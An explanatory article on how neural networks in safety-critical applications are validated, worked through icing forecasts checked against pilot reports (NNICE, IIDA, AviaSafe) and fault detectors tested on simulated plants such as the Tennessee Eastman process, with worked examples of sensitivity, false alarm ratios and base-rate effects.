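# Neural networks in safety-critical applications and why they require validation

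## Neural networks in safety-critical systems and what validating them means

A neural network is a computer program that uses a large set of numbers to turn inputs into an output. A training procedure, not a programmer, chooses those numbers. Forecasters use neural networks to predict where ice will form on aircraft, plant operators use them to detect faults in machinery, and doctors use them to help diagnose disease. In all three fields, a wrong output can injure or kill someone. The people who rely on a network therefore need evidence that it works, and validation is the process of gathering that evidence.

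A safety-critical system is a system whose failure can cause death, serious injury, or severe damage to property or the environment. Because this definition depends only on the consequences of failure, it covers more systems than it might seem to. In *Safety Critical Systems* (2002), the computer scientist John Knight counted pacemakers and flight controls, but also the emergency telephone service and the software engineers use to calculate the strength of a structure. That software only produces figures, but engineers assume the figures are correct, and if they are wrong, a bridge designed with them may be defective.

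Many neural networks, like the bridge software, have an advisory role. They inform a person or another system, which then makes the decision. Under direct control, the network's output takes effect without anyone deciding in between. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA (the European Union Aviation Safety Agency), grades the steps between the two. At Level 1, the human makes every decision and carries out every action. A Level 2 system can select and carry out actions itself while a human watches and can override it. A Level 3 system has full authority, and in June 2026 EASA published draft guidance that extends to operations where the human is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). The US medical regulator, the FDA (Food and Drug Administration), describes a similar range in its glossary, from a product that shows a radiologist where an abnormality may be to one that identifies normal X-rays and writes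 the reports on its own.

An advisory network needs little validation only if the person using it has some other way of knowing when it is wrong. In a paper for a conference of aviation directors, EASA (2026) took about the right approach to software tools when it said that a tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently checks its outputs, but does need it if people rely on the output unchecked in safety-related work. A pilot who reads an icing forecast before departure, for example, cannot check it against the cloud itself.

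### From one unit to a trained network

The smallest part of a network is the unit, which computes

y = f(w·x + b)

Here x is a list of input numbers, w is a list of weights, one for each input, and b is a number called the bias. The dot means multiplying each input by its weight and adding up the products. The function f then applies a nonlinear transformation to the result. A common choice is the logistic function, f(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

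Suppose one unit estimates the chance of icing from relative humidity, expressed as a fraction, and degrees Celsius below freezing, divided by ten. At 90% humidity and 8 degrees below freezing, x = (0.9, 0.8). With invented weights of 4 and 2 and a bias of −4, the sum is 3.6 + 1.6 − 4 = 1.2, and the output is 0.77. At 50% humidity and the same temperature, the sum falls to −0.4 and the output to 0.40.

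A single unit can only weigh its inputs against each other, so real networks arrange units in layers, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. The bend in f lets each further layer represent patterns that the layer before could not. Without it, two layers would compute W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, which multiplies out to a single layer with different weights. Deep learning means training networks with several such layers between input and output.

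Training needs examples with known answers. A cost function measures how far the network's output lies from the answer, and the training procedure nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the cost:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

where L is the cost and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Say a pilot did meet ice in the weather above. The right answer was 1 and the unit's output was 0.77, too low by 0.23. For a logistic unit with the usual cost function, the rule comes down to adding (learning rate × error × input) to each weight. With a learning rate of 0.5 the weights move from 4 and 2 to about 4.10 and 2.09, the bias moves from −4 to about −3.88, and the output for the same weather rises to 0.82. Training a large network repeats this step over the whole set of examples, many times.

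Nobody writes down how the network should behave at any point in this procedure. In their survey *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* (2023), Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues write that the training examples specify the intended function only implicitly. In conventional safety engineering, engineers write requirements, programmers turn each requirement into code, and a reviewer can check the code against the requirement. A reviewer who opens a network finds weights. A single layer of 100 units with 100 inputs each has 10,100 of them (biases included), and none corresponds to a requirement. The reviewer can check the code that multiplies inputs by weights, but the network's behaviour does not come from that code. EASA told the aviation directors that nobody can separate the behaviour of such a model from the data and the learning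 process behind it.

Engineers can still write a requirement for the system as a whole, such as "warn of at least nine icing encounters in ten", and a trained network usually gives the same output for the same input, so tests are repeatable. Written specifications were never a guarantee either. Knight found defective ones behind many serious failures, and he traced the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter to a wrong assumption about units of measurement that nobody checked. But that assumption was in the ground software, where a careful reader could have found it. A network has no equivalent line of code to read, and researchers disagree about how far methods for inspecting networks can make up for that.

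### Three applications and the price of an error

An icing network takes in measurements and weather-model output, such as temperature, humidity and satellite readings, and estimates the probability or severity of icing at each location and altitude. If it misses icing, an aircraft may fly without warning into conditions that coat its wings with ice; a false alarm causes a detour, extra fuel use and delay. A fault detector takes in sensor readings from a plant or machine (pressures, flows, vibration) and outputs "normal" or the name of a fault. A missed fault can lead to a fire or a toxic release, and a false alarm can cause a needless shutdown. A diagnostic network takes in an image or a patient's record and outputs a probability of disease or marks a suspicious spot. A missed diagnosis delays treatment, while a false alarm sends a healthy person for further tests, some of which carry their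 own risks.

False alarms are a safety problem too, even though the miss looks far worse in each pair. A designer who wants to avoid misses might set the network to raise an alarm at the slightest sign, but Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues warn that too many false alarms can create new hazards, because they overload the people who have to respond and can set off errors in other safety functions. Operators who have responded to many false alarms may well be slow to respond to the next alarm.

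### Verification, validation and the "validation set"

In engineering, verification means checking that a system meets its written specification, while validation means checking that it does what its users need under real conditions. For example, the specification for a fault detector might list fifteen faults and require a response to each within a second. A detector that meets this requirement passes verification, but it fails validation if the most common fault in the plant is one that the specification does not list.

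The terms "verification" and "validation" are not used consistently. Weather forecasters say "verification" when they compare forecasts with observations, which an engineer would count as part of validation. The general industrial safety standard IEC 61508, as Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues summarise it, even describes validation as confirming from evidence that a system has met its specification. That definition is weak for a learned system because its specification lacks detail.

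Machine learning adds a third meaning of "validation", which causes trouble. Developers usually split their data into parts. The network learns its weights from the training set. The developers then compare candidate networks on a second part, which they call the validation set, and keep the best. *From X-Rays to AI*, a handbook on medical imaging rules, uses the better name "tuning data" for this part and reserves "testing data" for an independent set that the training algorithm never sees. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices, the FDA asked manufacturers not to use "validation" for training and tuning. The regulatory affairs society RAPS reported that the agency uses the word to mean confirming that a product can consistently meet the requirements for its intended use.

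A network's score on the tuning set overstates its accuracy too much to serve as evidence. If a developer tests twenty networks on 100 cases, and each network is right 90% of the time, luck will spread their scores by a few points either way. If their errors are independent, the best of the twenty will typically score about 95%. The developer who picks that network will report 95%, but it will still be right only about 90% of the time on new cases.

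### Counting right and wrong outputs

Any test of a network compares its outputs with the correct answers, which can be hard to determine even for ordinary software. When engineers tested the computerised shutdown system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain, it passed only 48% of the test cases. According to Knight, the main problem with many of the rest was that nobody could tell whether the system had passed. For a network, the correct answer may come from a pilot's report, a fault that an experimenter introduced on purpose, or a biopsy, and each of these can be wrong or missing.

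When the correct answer is known, every output falls into one of four categories. For example, suppose 10,000 people are tested for a disease that 1% of people have. The test detects 90% of the ill and correctly clears 90% of the healthy.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 (true alarms) | 990 (false alarms) | 1,080 |
| No alarm | 10 (misses) | 8,910 (correctly cleared) | 8,920 |
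| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system detects (90/100, or 90%). Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag (8,910/9,900, also 90%). Icing forecasters call sensitivity PODy and specificity PODn, for the probability of detecting a "yes" and a "no". The false alarm ratio is the share of alarms that are wrong (990/1,080, or about 92%).

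So a test that is "90% accurate" in every ordinary sense is right in only about 8% of its alarms. The healthy outnumber the ill by 99 to 1, and a tenth of a very large group is still a large group. In general, if p is the share of people who are ill, the share of alarms that are right is

p × sensitivity / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

With the same test, half the alarms are right at p = 10% and 90% are right at p = 50%. Laboratory data sets commonly use p = 50% because it makes training easier. A false alarm ratio from a study therefore means little unless the reader knows how common real cases were in that study and how common they will be in use.

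The test can still be useful. An alarm raises a person's chance of being ill from 1% to about 8%, and no alarm lowers it to about 0.1%. That may be enough to decide who should have a second, more expensive examination, but not whom to operate on. Overall accuracy, the share of all outputs that are right, is misleading because this test scores 90%, while one that never raised an alarm would score 99%.

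Most networks produce a number, and someone chooses the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more real cases but raises more false alarms, so sensitivity and specificity are meaningful only when given together, at a stated threshold. The number itself may matter too. A network is well calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives a probability of 70%, about 70% turn out to have the condition. If a network is poorly calibrated, a pilot or doctor who treats its output as the actual probability will misjudge the risk. Good calibration is not enough to make a network useful, though. A network that gave everyone in the example a probability of 1% would be perfectly calibrated but would not help a doctor identify which patients have the condition.

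### When the world differs from the training data

All these measures describe how a network performs on its test data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it receives in use. The FDA, which uses the term "data drift" for changes over time, lists ordinary causes: differences in medical practice between places, changes in who the patients are, trends in disease, and new ways of collecting data. An icing network may be used in a new region, and a fault detector may receive data from a replacement sensor. The share of real cases can also change, which affects alarms as shown in the arithmetic above.

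A basic network has no built-in way to signal that an input is unlike anything in its training data. For example, if the single icing unit's humidity sensor breaks and reads 300%, which is physically impossible, the sum becomes 12 + 1.6 − 4 = 9.6 and the unit outputs 0.9999, almost the maximum confidence.

Older safety standards dealt mainly with component failures. A system that uses a neural network may fail even when every component works as designed, because the conditions it meets were not in the training data. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues describe how this problem led the car industry to write an additional kind of standard. In medicine, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) says the FDA's draft guidance stresses two matters for validation, data drift and the control of changes to the device.

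### Kinds of evidence

Different kinds of evidence show different things about a network. Comparing icing forecasts with pilots' reports shows whether the forecasts match real weather, at least where aircraft fly. In simulated plants and laboratory machines, experimenters can introduce a known fault and see whether the network recognises it. Researchers can measure sensitivity and specificity on stored patient data, and use data from a hospital not involved in development (external validation) to check whether the figures hold elsewhere. Only a clinical trial can show whether doctors and patients do better with the network than without it.

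A mathematical proof can show that a network's outputs satisfy a stated property for every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody would think to test. Inspecting the model may reveal that it relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no reliable link to the condition of interest. Records from use show what the earlier tests missed. The first reviewers of safety-related networks also asked how much of this evidence is enough, and the answer depends heavily on how much harm an error would cause and whether anyone could catch it.

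## Checking icing forecasts against pilot reports

Aircraft pick up ice when they fly through supercooled water, droplets that are colder than 0 °C but still liquid. Small droplets can stay liquid well below freezing if they contain nothing for an ice crystal to grow on. They freeze when they hit a cold wing, which gives the crystals a solid surface to grow on. The ice forms a layer on the aircraft's forward surfaces, which changes its handling and in the most extreme cases reduces its lift (Young, Brown and McDonough, 2002, *An inferred icing climatology*). It can also interfere with propellers, steering controls, antennas and air intakes (Merket, 2026, *New aviation weather system improves US air travel efficiency and safety*). The risk is especially high in clouds with supercooled large droplets, such as freezing drizzle.

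How fast ice builds up depends on the temperature, the cloud's liquid water content and the size of the droplets. Large droplets hit the wing, while the airflow carries many of the smallest ones around it. As McCann (2005) explained in *NNICE*, forecasters can predict only the temperature with much accuracy. The other two depend partly on how fast the air is rising, since rising air cools and its vapour condenses, and forecasters know little about vertical motion, particularly in convective clouds (those that build into showers and thunderstorms). Earlier research had identified only the conditions for icing in general, roughly any cloud between 0 °C and −20 °C, so a warning based on them would cover a great deal of harmless cloud.

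### How NNICE estimates icing

Donald McCann developed NNICE at the US Aviation Weather Center, the government office that issues icing warnings to pilots. He based it on quantities that weather models predict better than liquid water. NNICE takes the temperature and relative humidity at each point of a weather model's grid. It also uses the model's data to compute the convective potential, which indicates how readily the air would rise to form convective cloud. Moist air that rises easily is more likely to produce liquid water, so patterns in these three inputs provide some information about icing.

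McCann trained two networks to relate these patterns to icing intensity. They differ in their transfer function, the function f that each unit applies to its weighted sum, and McCann wrote that this makes them behave differently. The network he called "conservative" diagnoses light icing well but has difficulty with moderate or heavier icing. The one he called "radical" finds heavier icing but is less good at lower intensities.

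In an invented example, light, moderate and severe icing produce sums of 0, 2 and 4. A logistic transfer function turns these into outputs of 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, which separate light from moderate icing clearly but make moderate and severe icing look much the same. A function that kept rising steeply would separate moderate from severe icing better.

Finally, NNICE combines the two networks' outputs to use the strengths of each. The result is a number on an intensity scale, so a user who wants a yes-or-no forecast has to choose a threshold. McCann concluded that the combination makes skilful forecasts of all intensities.

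Combining two models with different weaknesses is sensible, but it cannot add information missing from the inputs. Suppose two clouds have the same temperature, humidity and convective potential, but one contains supercooled droplets and the other has turned to ice crystals, which mostly bounce off a wing. NNICE would give both clouds the same output, and only observations can show how often this happens.

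### Scoring a forecast against pilot reports

Evaluators usually check icing forecasts against pilot reports, or PIREPs, in which pilots give the position, altitude and severity of icing, or sometimes say that there is none. In *Intercomparison of in-flight icing algorithms*, Brown, Thompson and colleagues (1997) worked out a method for scoring forecasts against these reports. Evaluators first apply a threshold to turn the forecast at each grid point into a "yes" or "no". They then compare each pilot report with the forecast at the nearest grid points and count the matches.

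These counts give PODy (here, the share of icing reports inside the warned airspace) and PODn (the share of no-icing reports outside it). The True Skill Statistic combines them:

True Skill Statistic = PODy + PODn − 1

A perfect forecast scores 1. A forecast that warned of icing everywhere would have a PODy of 1 and a PODn of 0, so it would score 0, as would a forecast that never warned. One drawback is that the statistic weights PODy and PODn equally. A forecast with a PODy of 0.95 and a PODn of 0.50 scores 0.45, the same as one with a PODy of 0.80 and a PODn of 0.65, but the first misses a quarter as many icing encounters.

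Evaluators also calculate the percentage of airspace that the forecast warns about, by area on the map and by volume. This percentage is a rough guide to overforecasting, because warning about more of the sky is an easy way to detect more icing. When Brown, Thompson and colleagues compared several algorithms from the 1990s, they found that every gain in detection came with a larger warned area.

### The 2001 assessment of IIDA

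The most thorough test that included NNICE was an evaluation of another system, the Integrated Icing Diagnostic Algorithm (IIDA). *Quality Assessment Report* (Brown, Mahoney and colleagues, 2001) evaluated IIDA for the US aviation authorities, who had to decide whether to put it into regular use. IIDA, which is not a neural network, combines satellite, radar and surface observations with a weather model's forecasts of temperature and humidity. Every hour it gives each grid point an icing "potential" between 0 and 1.

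IIDA uses pilot reports from the preceding hour as an input, so the evaluators scored it only on reports from the following hour, a precaution worth copying elsewhere. A test on the earlier reports would partly have checked whether IIDA could repeat its input.

Researchers compared IIDA with AIRMETs, the official warnings that human forecasters write every six hours. The table gives the results for 20 January to 21 March 2000, with PODy calculated for reports of moderate or worse icing.

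| | PODy | PODn | True Skill Statistic | Area warned | Volume warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIDA, threshold 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 45.0% | 7.6% |
| IIDA, threshold 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 38.1% | 5.6% |
| AIRMETs | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 28.0% | 10.3% |

IIDA's advantage over the AIRMETs is mainly in PODn and volume. The 2001 report also describes IIDA's detection rate at the lower threshold as significantly different from the AIRMETs' rate, but the 95% confidence intervals (0.81 to 0.85 and 0.75 to 0.83) overlap. A shorter account, Brown, Mahoney and Fowler's *Verification of the In-Flight Icing Diagnostic Algorithm (IIDA)*, says this difference is not significant but the difference in PODn is.

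The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the AIRMETs. An AIRMET has to cover an area of icing as it moves over six hours, and its format requires a flat top and bottom. IIDA describes a single moment and can follow the shape of the cloud. When the evaluators used an IIDA diagnosis as a forecast for later hours, it performed fairly well for three hours, but by six hours the AIRMETs did better.

Individual diagnoses varied widely around the two-month averages. At the 0.25 threshold, IIDA's PODy ranged from about 0.2 to 1.0, with the middle half of diagnoses between 0.6 and 0.9. Some of that spread comes from the small number of reports available at any one time, but a pilot who reads "75% detection" still can't expect that rate on every flight.

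Brown and colleagues made the comparison with NNICE in a second evaluation, which covered days and nights from January to March in 2000 and 2001. They also included VVICE, another of McCann's algorithms, which uses vertical air motion to estimate how much extra engine power an iced-up aircraft would need. The overall differences were small, but IIDA did somewhat better, more clearly in 2001.

The evaluators plotted NNICE's scores instead of tabulating them, so this comparison relies on their description. They chose thresholds at which NNICE, IIDA and the AIRMETs detected similar shares of the icing. At those thresholds NNICE had a lower PODn than the other two, meaning it gave more unnecessary warnings, and in most weeks it warned about a larger volume of airspace than IIDA. Brown, Kane and colleagues' *Evidence of Improvements in the Quality of In-Flight Icing Algorithms* reports an earlier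 comparison, of 110 forecasts per algorithm from the winter of 1997–98, in which IIDA also warned about less airspace than NNICE for a given detection rate.

NNICE did better in some conditions. Its detection rate stayed high towards March 2001, while the rates for the AIRMETs and VVICE fell. Above 15,000 feet, it detected icing somewhat better than IIDA did.

IIDA had satellite images, radar, surface observations and recent pilot reports, while NNICE had only the output of a weather model, so this result does not show that a hand-built system beats a neural network. Satellite images show where there is no cloud, and therefore no icing, which probably explains a good part of IIDA's higher PODn. The evaluators compared complete products, which is the comparison a pilot needs. Testing whether the network itself was at fault would have required training one on IIDA's inputs.

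### Why pilot reports cannot give a false alarm ratio

The false alarm ratio measures how often a warning is wrong, but Brown and colleagues deliberately left it out because pilot reports overrepresent icing. Mahoney and colleagues (1998) point out in *Verification of the Aviation Weather Center's In-Flight Aviation Weather Advisories* that pilots have to report icing but do not necessarily have to report its absence. Their counts for one time of day over 13 months total 8,466 reports of icing and 692 of no icing, or about twelve to one. Most of the sky is free of icing most of the time, so a representative sample would contain more reports of no icing than of icing.

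The false alarm ratio depends on how common real cases are, as the disease example in the previous section showed. Suppose pilots send 200 icing reports and 100 no-icing reports, and a forecast has a PODy of 0.80 and a PODn of 0.65. The right-hand column of the table shows what the same forecast would score if icing-free cases were really ten times as common as icing.

| | As reported | Icing-free cases ten times as common |
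|---|---|---|
| Icing cases | 200 | 200 |
| Icing-free cases | 100 | 2,000 |
| Correct warnings | 160 | 160 |
| False warnings | 35 | 700 |
| False alarm ratio | 18% | 81% |
| True Skill Statistic | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Someone who calculated the false alarm ratio from the pilot reports would tell pilots that fewer than one warning in five is wrong, when the correct figure is four in five. The True Skill Statistic does not depend on the proportion of icing cases, because PODy uses only the icing cases and PODn uses only the icing-free ones.

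The same thing happens with the real data from 2000. At the 0.15 threshold, IIDA's published rates and report counts imply a false alarm ratio of 21% if one counts icing reports of every severity, and 39% if one counts only moderate or worse icing. The evaluators also had 56,597 reports of clear sky above the aircraft, which imply no icing there. Adding those to the no-icing reports raises the ratio to 65%, although IIDA's forecasts are the same in all three calculations.

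This problem can also affect PODn. IIDA correctly forecast no icing for 62% of the explicit no-icing reports but 90% of the clear-sky ones, because clear sky is an easy case. Pooling the two groups would raise PODn from 0.62 to about 0.87 without any change in the forecast. PODn figures from two studies are comparable only if both studies used the same kind of no-icing report.

The missing base rate also makes it hard to turn an icing score into a probability. IIDA's values were not calibrated in 2001. Brown and colleagues wrote that calibration would be fairly straightforward if pilots reported systematically, but is much more difficult because they don't. The later products described in the National Center for Atmospheric Research's *Icing Products (CIP/FIP)* include what it calls calibrated probabilities. These never reach 100% because the available data cannot establish with certainty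 that there is icing at a given point.

### Encounters that nobody reports

PODy is a fair measure only if the icing that pilots report resembles the icing they would meet without a forecast. It may not, because pilots use forecasts to avoid ice. Suppose 1,000 aircraft would run into icing if nobody had a forecast, 800 of them in warned airspace. The forecast's true PODy is 0.80. If half of those 800 pilots read the warning and fly around the area, 400 reports come from inside it and 200 from outside, and the measured PODy falls to 0.67 even though the forecast is just as accurate.

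Warnings can also make PODy too high, because pilots who have read one may watch for ice and report it more readily. If nobody changed course, but 60% of the pilots who met icing inside the warned airspace reported it and only 30% of those outside did, there would be 480 reports from inside and 60 from outside, and PODy would be 0.89. Nobody can tell from the reports alone which effect is larger.

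Pilot reports provide the least evidence about severe icing, the kind most likely to bring an aircraft down. Mahoney and colleagues describe avoidance as a particular problem here, since aircraft stay away once other pilots have reported where the icing is. In their counts from 2000, Brown and colleagues had 5,440 reports of moderate or worse icing but only 191 of severe icing, and they counted a report once for each altitude level it covered. At the 0.25 threshold, IIDA's detection of severe icing varied between 0.53 and 0.89 depending on the time of day, which the evaluators attributed mostly to the small number of reports.

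The small numbers for IIDA's separate large-droplet output also need careful interpretation. Brown and colleagues describe this output as very efficient at detecting severe icing. It covered 32% of the severe reports while warning about only 0.3% of the airspace. But about two-thirds of the severe reports came from outside the warned airspace, so a pilot could not safely rely on this output alone.

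Another weakness of pilot reports is that they come from busy air routes, so they provide little information about conditions elsewhere. Severity is the pilot's own judgement and depends partly on the size of the aircraft. Mahoney and colleagues also distinguish a forecast's accuracy from its value to its users. To measure value, researchers would need hard-to-get data on what pilots did with a forecast and what happened to them.

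An instrument at a fixed site avoids several of these problems because it records the absence of ice as well as its presence. In *Evaluation of Low-Level Aircraft Icing Forecasts from Mt. Washington Summit Observations*, Stanley, Koermer and Ryerson used ice detectors on the New Hampshire mountain to check forecasts from December 2000 to April 2001. Only four pilot reports that season were close enough and low enough to count, too few to test the forecasts. None of the forecasting methods, which included NNICE, VVICE and IIDA, was right more than 77% of the time, and the average was around 60%.

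Stanley and colleagues also checked whether the forecast intensities corresponded to different amounts of liquid water at the summit. The amounts did not differ clearly between NNICE's "none", "trace" and "light" forecasts, but NNICE was the only method whose "moderate" forecasts differed clearly from all the lower categories. This supports McCann's claim for heavier icing but not for lighter icing.

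The summit is an unusually hard test. Air rises as it crosses the mountain, which makes icing more frequent and heavier than in the free air at the same height, and weather models flatten the terrain. Stanley and colleagues also tested an Air Force decision tree, and traced 67 of 100 missed cases to a weather model that made the air too dry. NNICE also takes its humidity from a weather model, so it could fail the same way even if the network had learned its task perfectly.

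Specially equipped research aircraft can measure icing where aircraft fly. In *Statistical Models of Aircraft Icing*, Pocernich, Wolff and Fowler describe data from these aircraft as less subjective than pilots' reports. But there are few such aircraft, and they cannot sample a whole country every hour.

### Icing forecasts in 2026

The current US icing forecast does not appear to use a neural network. On 30 March 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) started its Domestic Aviation Forecast System, following safety recommendations from the aviation authority and the accident investigators. According to the National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 25-80* (2026), the system calculates the probability and severity of icing, and the potential for large droplets, from the output of a physical weather model. The forecasts extend up to 18 hours ahead on a 3-kilometre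 grid, at every 500 feet of altitude. Neither the notice nor Merket's article about the system mentions a component trained on data.

The new system mostly uses the weather model's forecast of liquid water content, whereas the previous version used total water. McCann had designed NNICE to avoid relying on liquid water forecasts. In the 2001 assessment, liquid water forecasts from the weather model then in use covered only 26% of the reports of moderate or worse icing. NOAA evidently has more confidence in such forecasts now, though the notice includes no scores against pilot reports.

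*AviaSafe* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural forecaster for aviation that predicts cloud water, cloud ice, rain and snow worldwide for up to seven days. The network also uses a formula from aviation meteorology to identify air likely to contain supercooled water. The researchers trained it on ERA5 data from 2018 to 2023 and tested it on data from 2024. ERA5 is a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that a European forecasting centre makes by running a physical model and correcting it with observations. AviaSafe had a lower error than FuXi, an established neural forecaster, in 93.7% of the combinations of variable and forecast time.

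This is good evidence that AviaSafe can predict what ERA5 will contain, but much weaker evidence that it can predict ice on aircraft, because Zhu and colleagues did not compare its forecasts with any icing encounters. They also could not compare its cloud forecasts with the European centre's operational ones, because the necessary data were unavailable for the test period.

ERA5, which is treated as the correct answer here, comes from a physical weather model. Zhu and colleagues write that such models often turn liquid water into ice too early, which leads to missed icing forecasts. If ERA5 shares this fault, a network trained on it will learn to underestimate supercooled water, and a test against ERA5 will count those underestimates as correct. A pilot report of icing in a cloud where the network predicted none could expose the error.

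AviaSafe was also tested on a grid much coarser than the scale of a flight, with one point per degree of latitude, or about every 110 kilometres. Some of the detailed results are for heights that matter little to pilots. One example is cloud liquid water at a pressure of 100 hectopascals, roughly 16 kilometres up and above the cruising height of airliners. Zhu and colleagues say their next steps are to increase the resolution and use observations.

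### Ice crystals in jet engines

Better observations make it possible to calculate a false alarm ratio, as a study of a different hazard, ice-crystal icing, shows. This happens at high altitude, where a jet engine can take in large numbers of ice particles that build up inside it and damage it or reduce its power. The particles can also block the tubes that measure airspeed. In *A novel machine learning retrieval for the detection of ice crystal icing*, Aricò, Piontek and colleagues (2025) built a detector that uses images from a weather satellite over Europe. The detector is a random forest, not a neural network, and averages the outputs of a thousand decision trees.

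The researchers took the correct answers from radar and laser measurements by two other satellites that had flown over the same clouds. They counted a location as dangerous if the cloud held at least half a gram of ice per cubic metre at cruising height, between 9 and 13 kilometres. The instruments measured everything along their track, including places where no pilot was present to report ice. Of 165,139 matched locations, only 889 were dangerous.

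The detector found 83% of the dangerous locations, and 51% of its alarms were false. Both figures are medians from 100 repetitions, each with five different satellite tracks held back for testing. The false alarm ratio varied widely between repetitions, and Aricò and colleagues say the method may need more data. In some of the false alarms, the dangerous ice was present but below cruising height. The weather satellite observes mainly the tops of clouds, so it is poorly suited to distinguishing these cases from ice at cruising height.

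The false alarm ratio would probably be higher than 51% in regular use, because every test track contained at least one dangerous location, while most of the sky on most days contains none. Adding tracks without dangerous ice to the test could add false alarms but no correct alarms.

Aricò and colleagues also checked the detector against real encounters. Lufthansa had recorded 100 cases of ice-crystal icing in 2016, ten of them in Europe. The detector needs daylight, so the researchers excluded three of the European cases that happened at night. It detected four of the remaining seven. This is the only part of the study that tests whether the satellite measure of dangerous ice matches icing on actual flights. But with seven events, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 18% to 90%, which is too wide to confirm or contradict the figure of 83%.

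## Testing fault detectors on simulated plants and laboratory machines

Engineers who test fault detectors can cause the fault themselves, in a simulated plant or on a laboratory machine, so they know what went wrong and when it started. Icing researchers, by contrast, have to wait for an aircraft to meet ice and for someone to report it. But the engineers don't know whether a detector that finds the faults they cause will also find the ones that develop on their own in a working plant.

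### Classifiers and autoencoders

A classifier learns from labelled examples of each fault. Engineers record sensor readings under normal conditions and under each fault, and the network learns to give every label a score, z. In the usual design it then converts the scores into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + …)

These probabilities always add up to 1, so a fault missing from the training data still gets one of the existing labels. Suppose the labels are "normal", "worn bearing" and "stuck valve", and a cracked shaft produces scores of 1, 4 and 0. The classifier will report a worn bearing with a probability of 94%, and the maintenance crew will replace a good bearing. With scores of 4, 1 and 0, it would report that the machine was normal with the same probability.

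Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, prefer a classifier with a separate yes-or-no output for each fault, which can report two faults at once or none. They caution that a report of no faults rules out only the known ones, so the machine may still be unhealthy.

An autoencoder needs no examples of faults. It compresses the readings x into fewer numbers and then rebuilds them as x̂. Engineers train it on normal operation only, until the rebuilt readings are close to the originals. In use, it raises an alarm when the reconstruction error passes a threshold:

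‖x − x̂‖² = (x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + …

For example, a pump's flow and motor current might normally rise and fall together. With both measured in standard deviations from their averages, an autoencoder could compress the two readings into one number, roughly the pump's load, and rebuild them from it. If the flow is 1.0 and the current is 1.1, it rebuilds both as 1.05, and the sum of the squared errors is 0.005. If a blockage cuts the flow to −1 while the current is +1, readings that are unusual only in combination, it rebuilds both as 0, and the sum is 2.

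An autoencoder can therefore detect a fault that nobody has seen before, provided the fault disturbs the normal pattern. But if a control error runs the pump too fast, flow and current might both rise to 3. The autoencoder could rebuild both correctly and raise no alarm, even though a simple limit on either sensor would have caught the problem.

An autoencoder can't identify the fault, but it can help locate it. In *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026) calculated how much each sensor contributed to the autoencoder's error. When they changed the temperature of the cooling water entering a simulated reactor, the cooling-water flow contributed most, which would send a maintenance crew to the right part of the plant.

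They set their threshold at the mean error on normal data plus three standard deviations, and called this a 99.73% confidence level. That percentage applies to a bell-shaped distribution with a limit on each side, but squared errors have a longer upper tail. If the error were the sum of ten independent squared deviations, about 0.9% of normal readings would exceed the threshold, over three times the 0.27% implied by the confidence level. Counting false alarms on fresh normal data is safer than calculating them from a formula.

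### The Tennessee Eastman process

The simulated reactor is part of the Tennessee Eastman process, a computer model of a chemical plant that Downs and Vogel based on a real process in 1993. The plant has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper, and it turns four reactants into two products and a by-product. Researchers can introduce about 20 faults, such as the loss of a feed, a change in cooling-water temperature or a change in the reaction kinetics.

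According to *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis with Random Bernoulli Features for Process Monitoring* (2025), the data cover 41 measurements and 11 variables that the control system adjusts, and the fault in each test run starts after eight hours. Researchers usually report the fault detection rate, or sensitivity, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of normal readings that trigger an alarm (1 − specificity). The false alarm rate is different from the false alarm ratio.

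Ammar Khodja and colleagues compared five detectors on 17 of the faults. The table gives the scores, in per cent, of three detectors on five of those faults. The first detector checks each sensor against its own limits, and the last predicts each sensor from all the others with ordinary linear regression.

| Fault | Limits on single sensors | Autoencoder | Linear regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of feed A | 87 | 86 | 100 |
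| Condenser cooling-water temperature | 41 | 66 | 100 |
| Reactor cooling-water temperature (fault 11) | 72 | 52 | 70 |
| Temperature of feed C | 49 | 19 | 66 |
| Unknown (fault 19) | 42 | 10 | 69 |

The published table labels these figures "accuracy", but they probably reflect mainly sensitivity. A detector with few false alarms can have an accuracy as low as 10% only if nearly all the test readings were faulty.

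The linear regressions beat the autoencoder on all 17 faults, and the single-sensor limits beat it on 16. False alarms may account for some of the limits' success, though. If 52 sensors varied independently and each had a 0.27% chance of crossing its limits, at least one would do so in about 13% of normal readings. Ammar Khodja and colleagues don't give the false alarm rates needed to check this. A second neural network, which used changes in the readings over time, scored 98% or more on most of the easier faults but between 20% and 29% on four of the others.

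Their abstract gives the linear regressions' detection rates as 80% to 100% "across various fault scenarios", but the table shows rates below 70% for five faults. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) lists all five among nine faults that it calls challenging, so these faults are difficult for more than one set of detectors.

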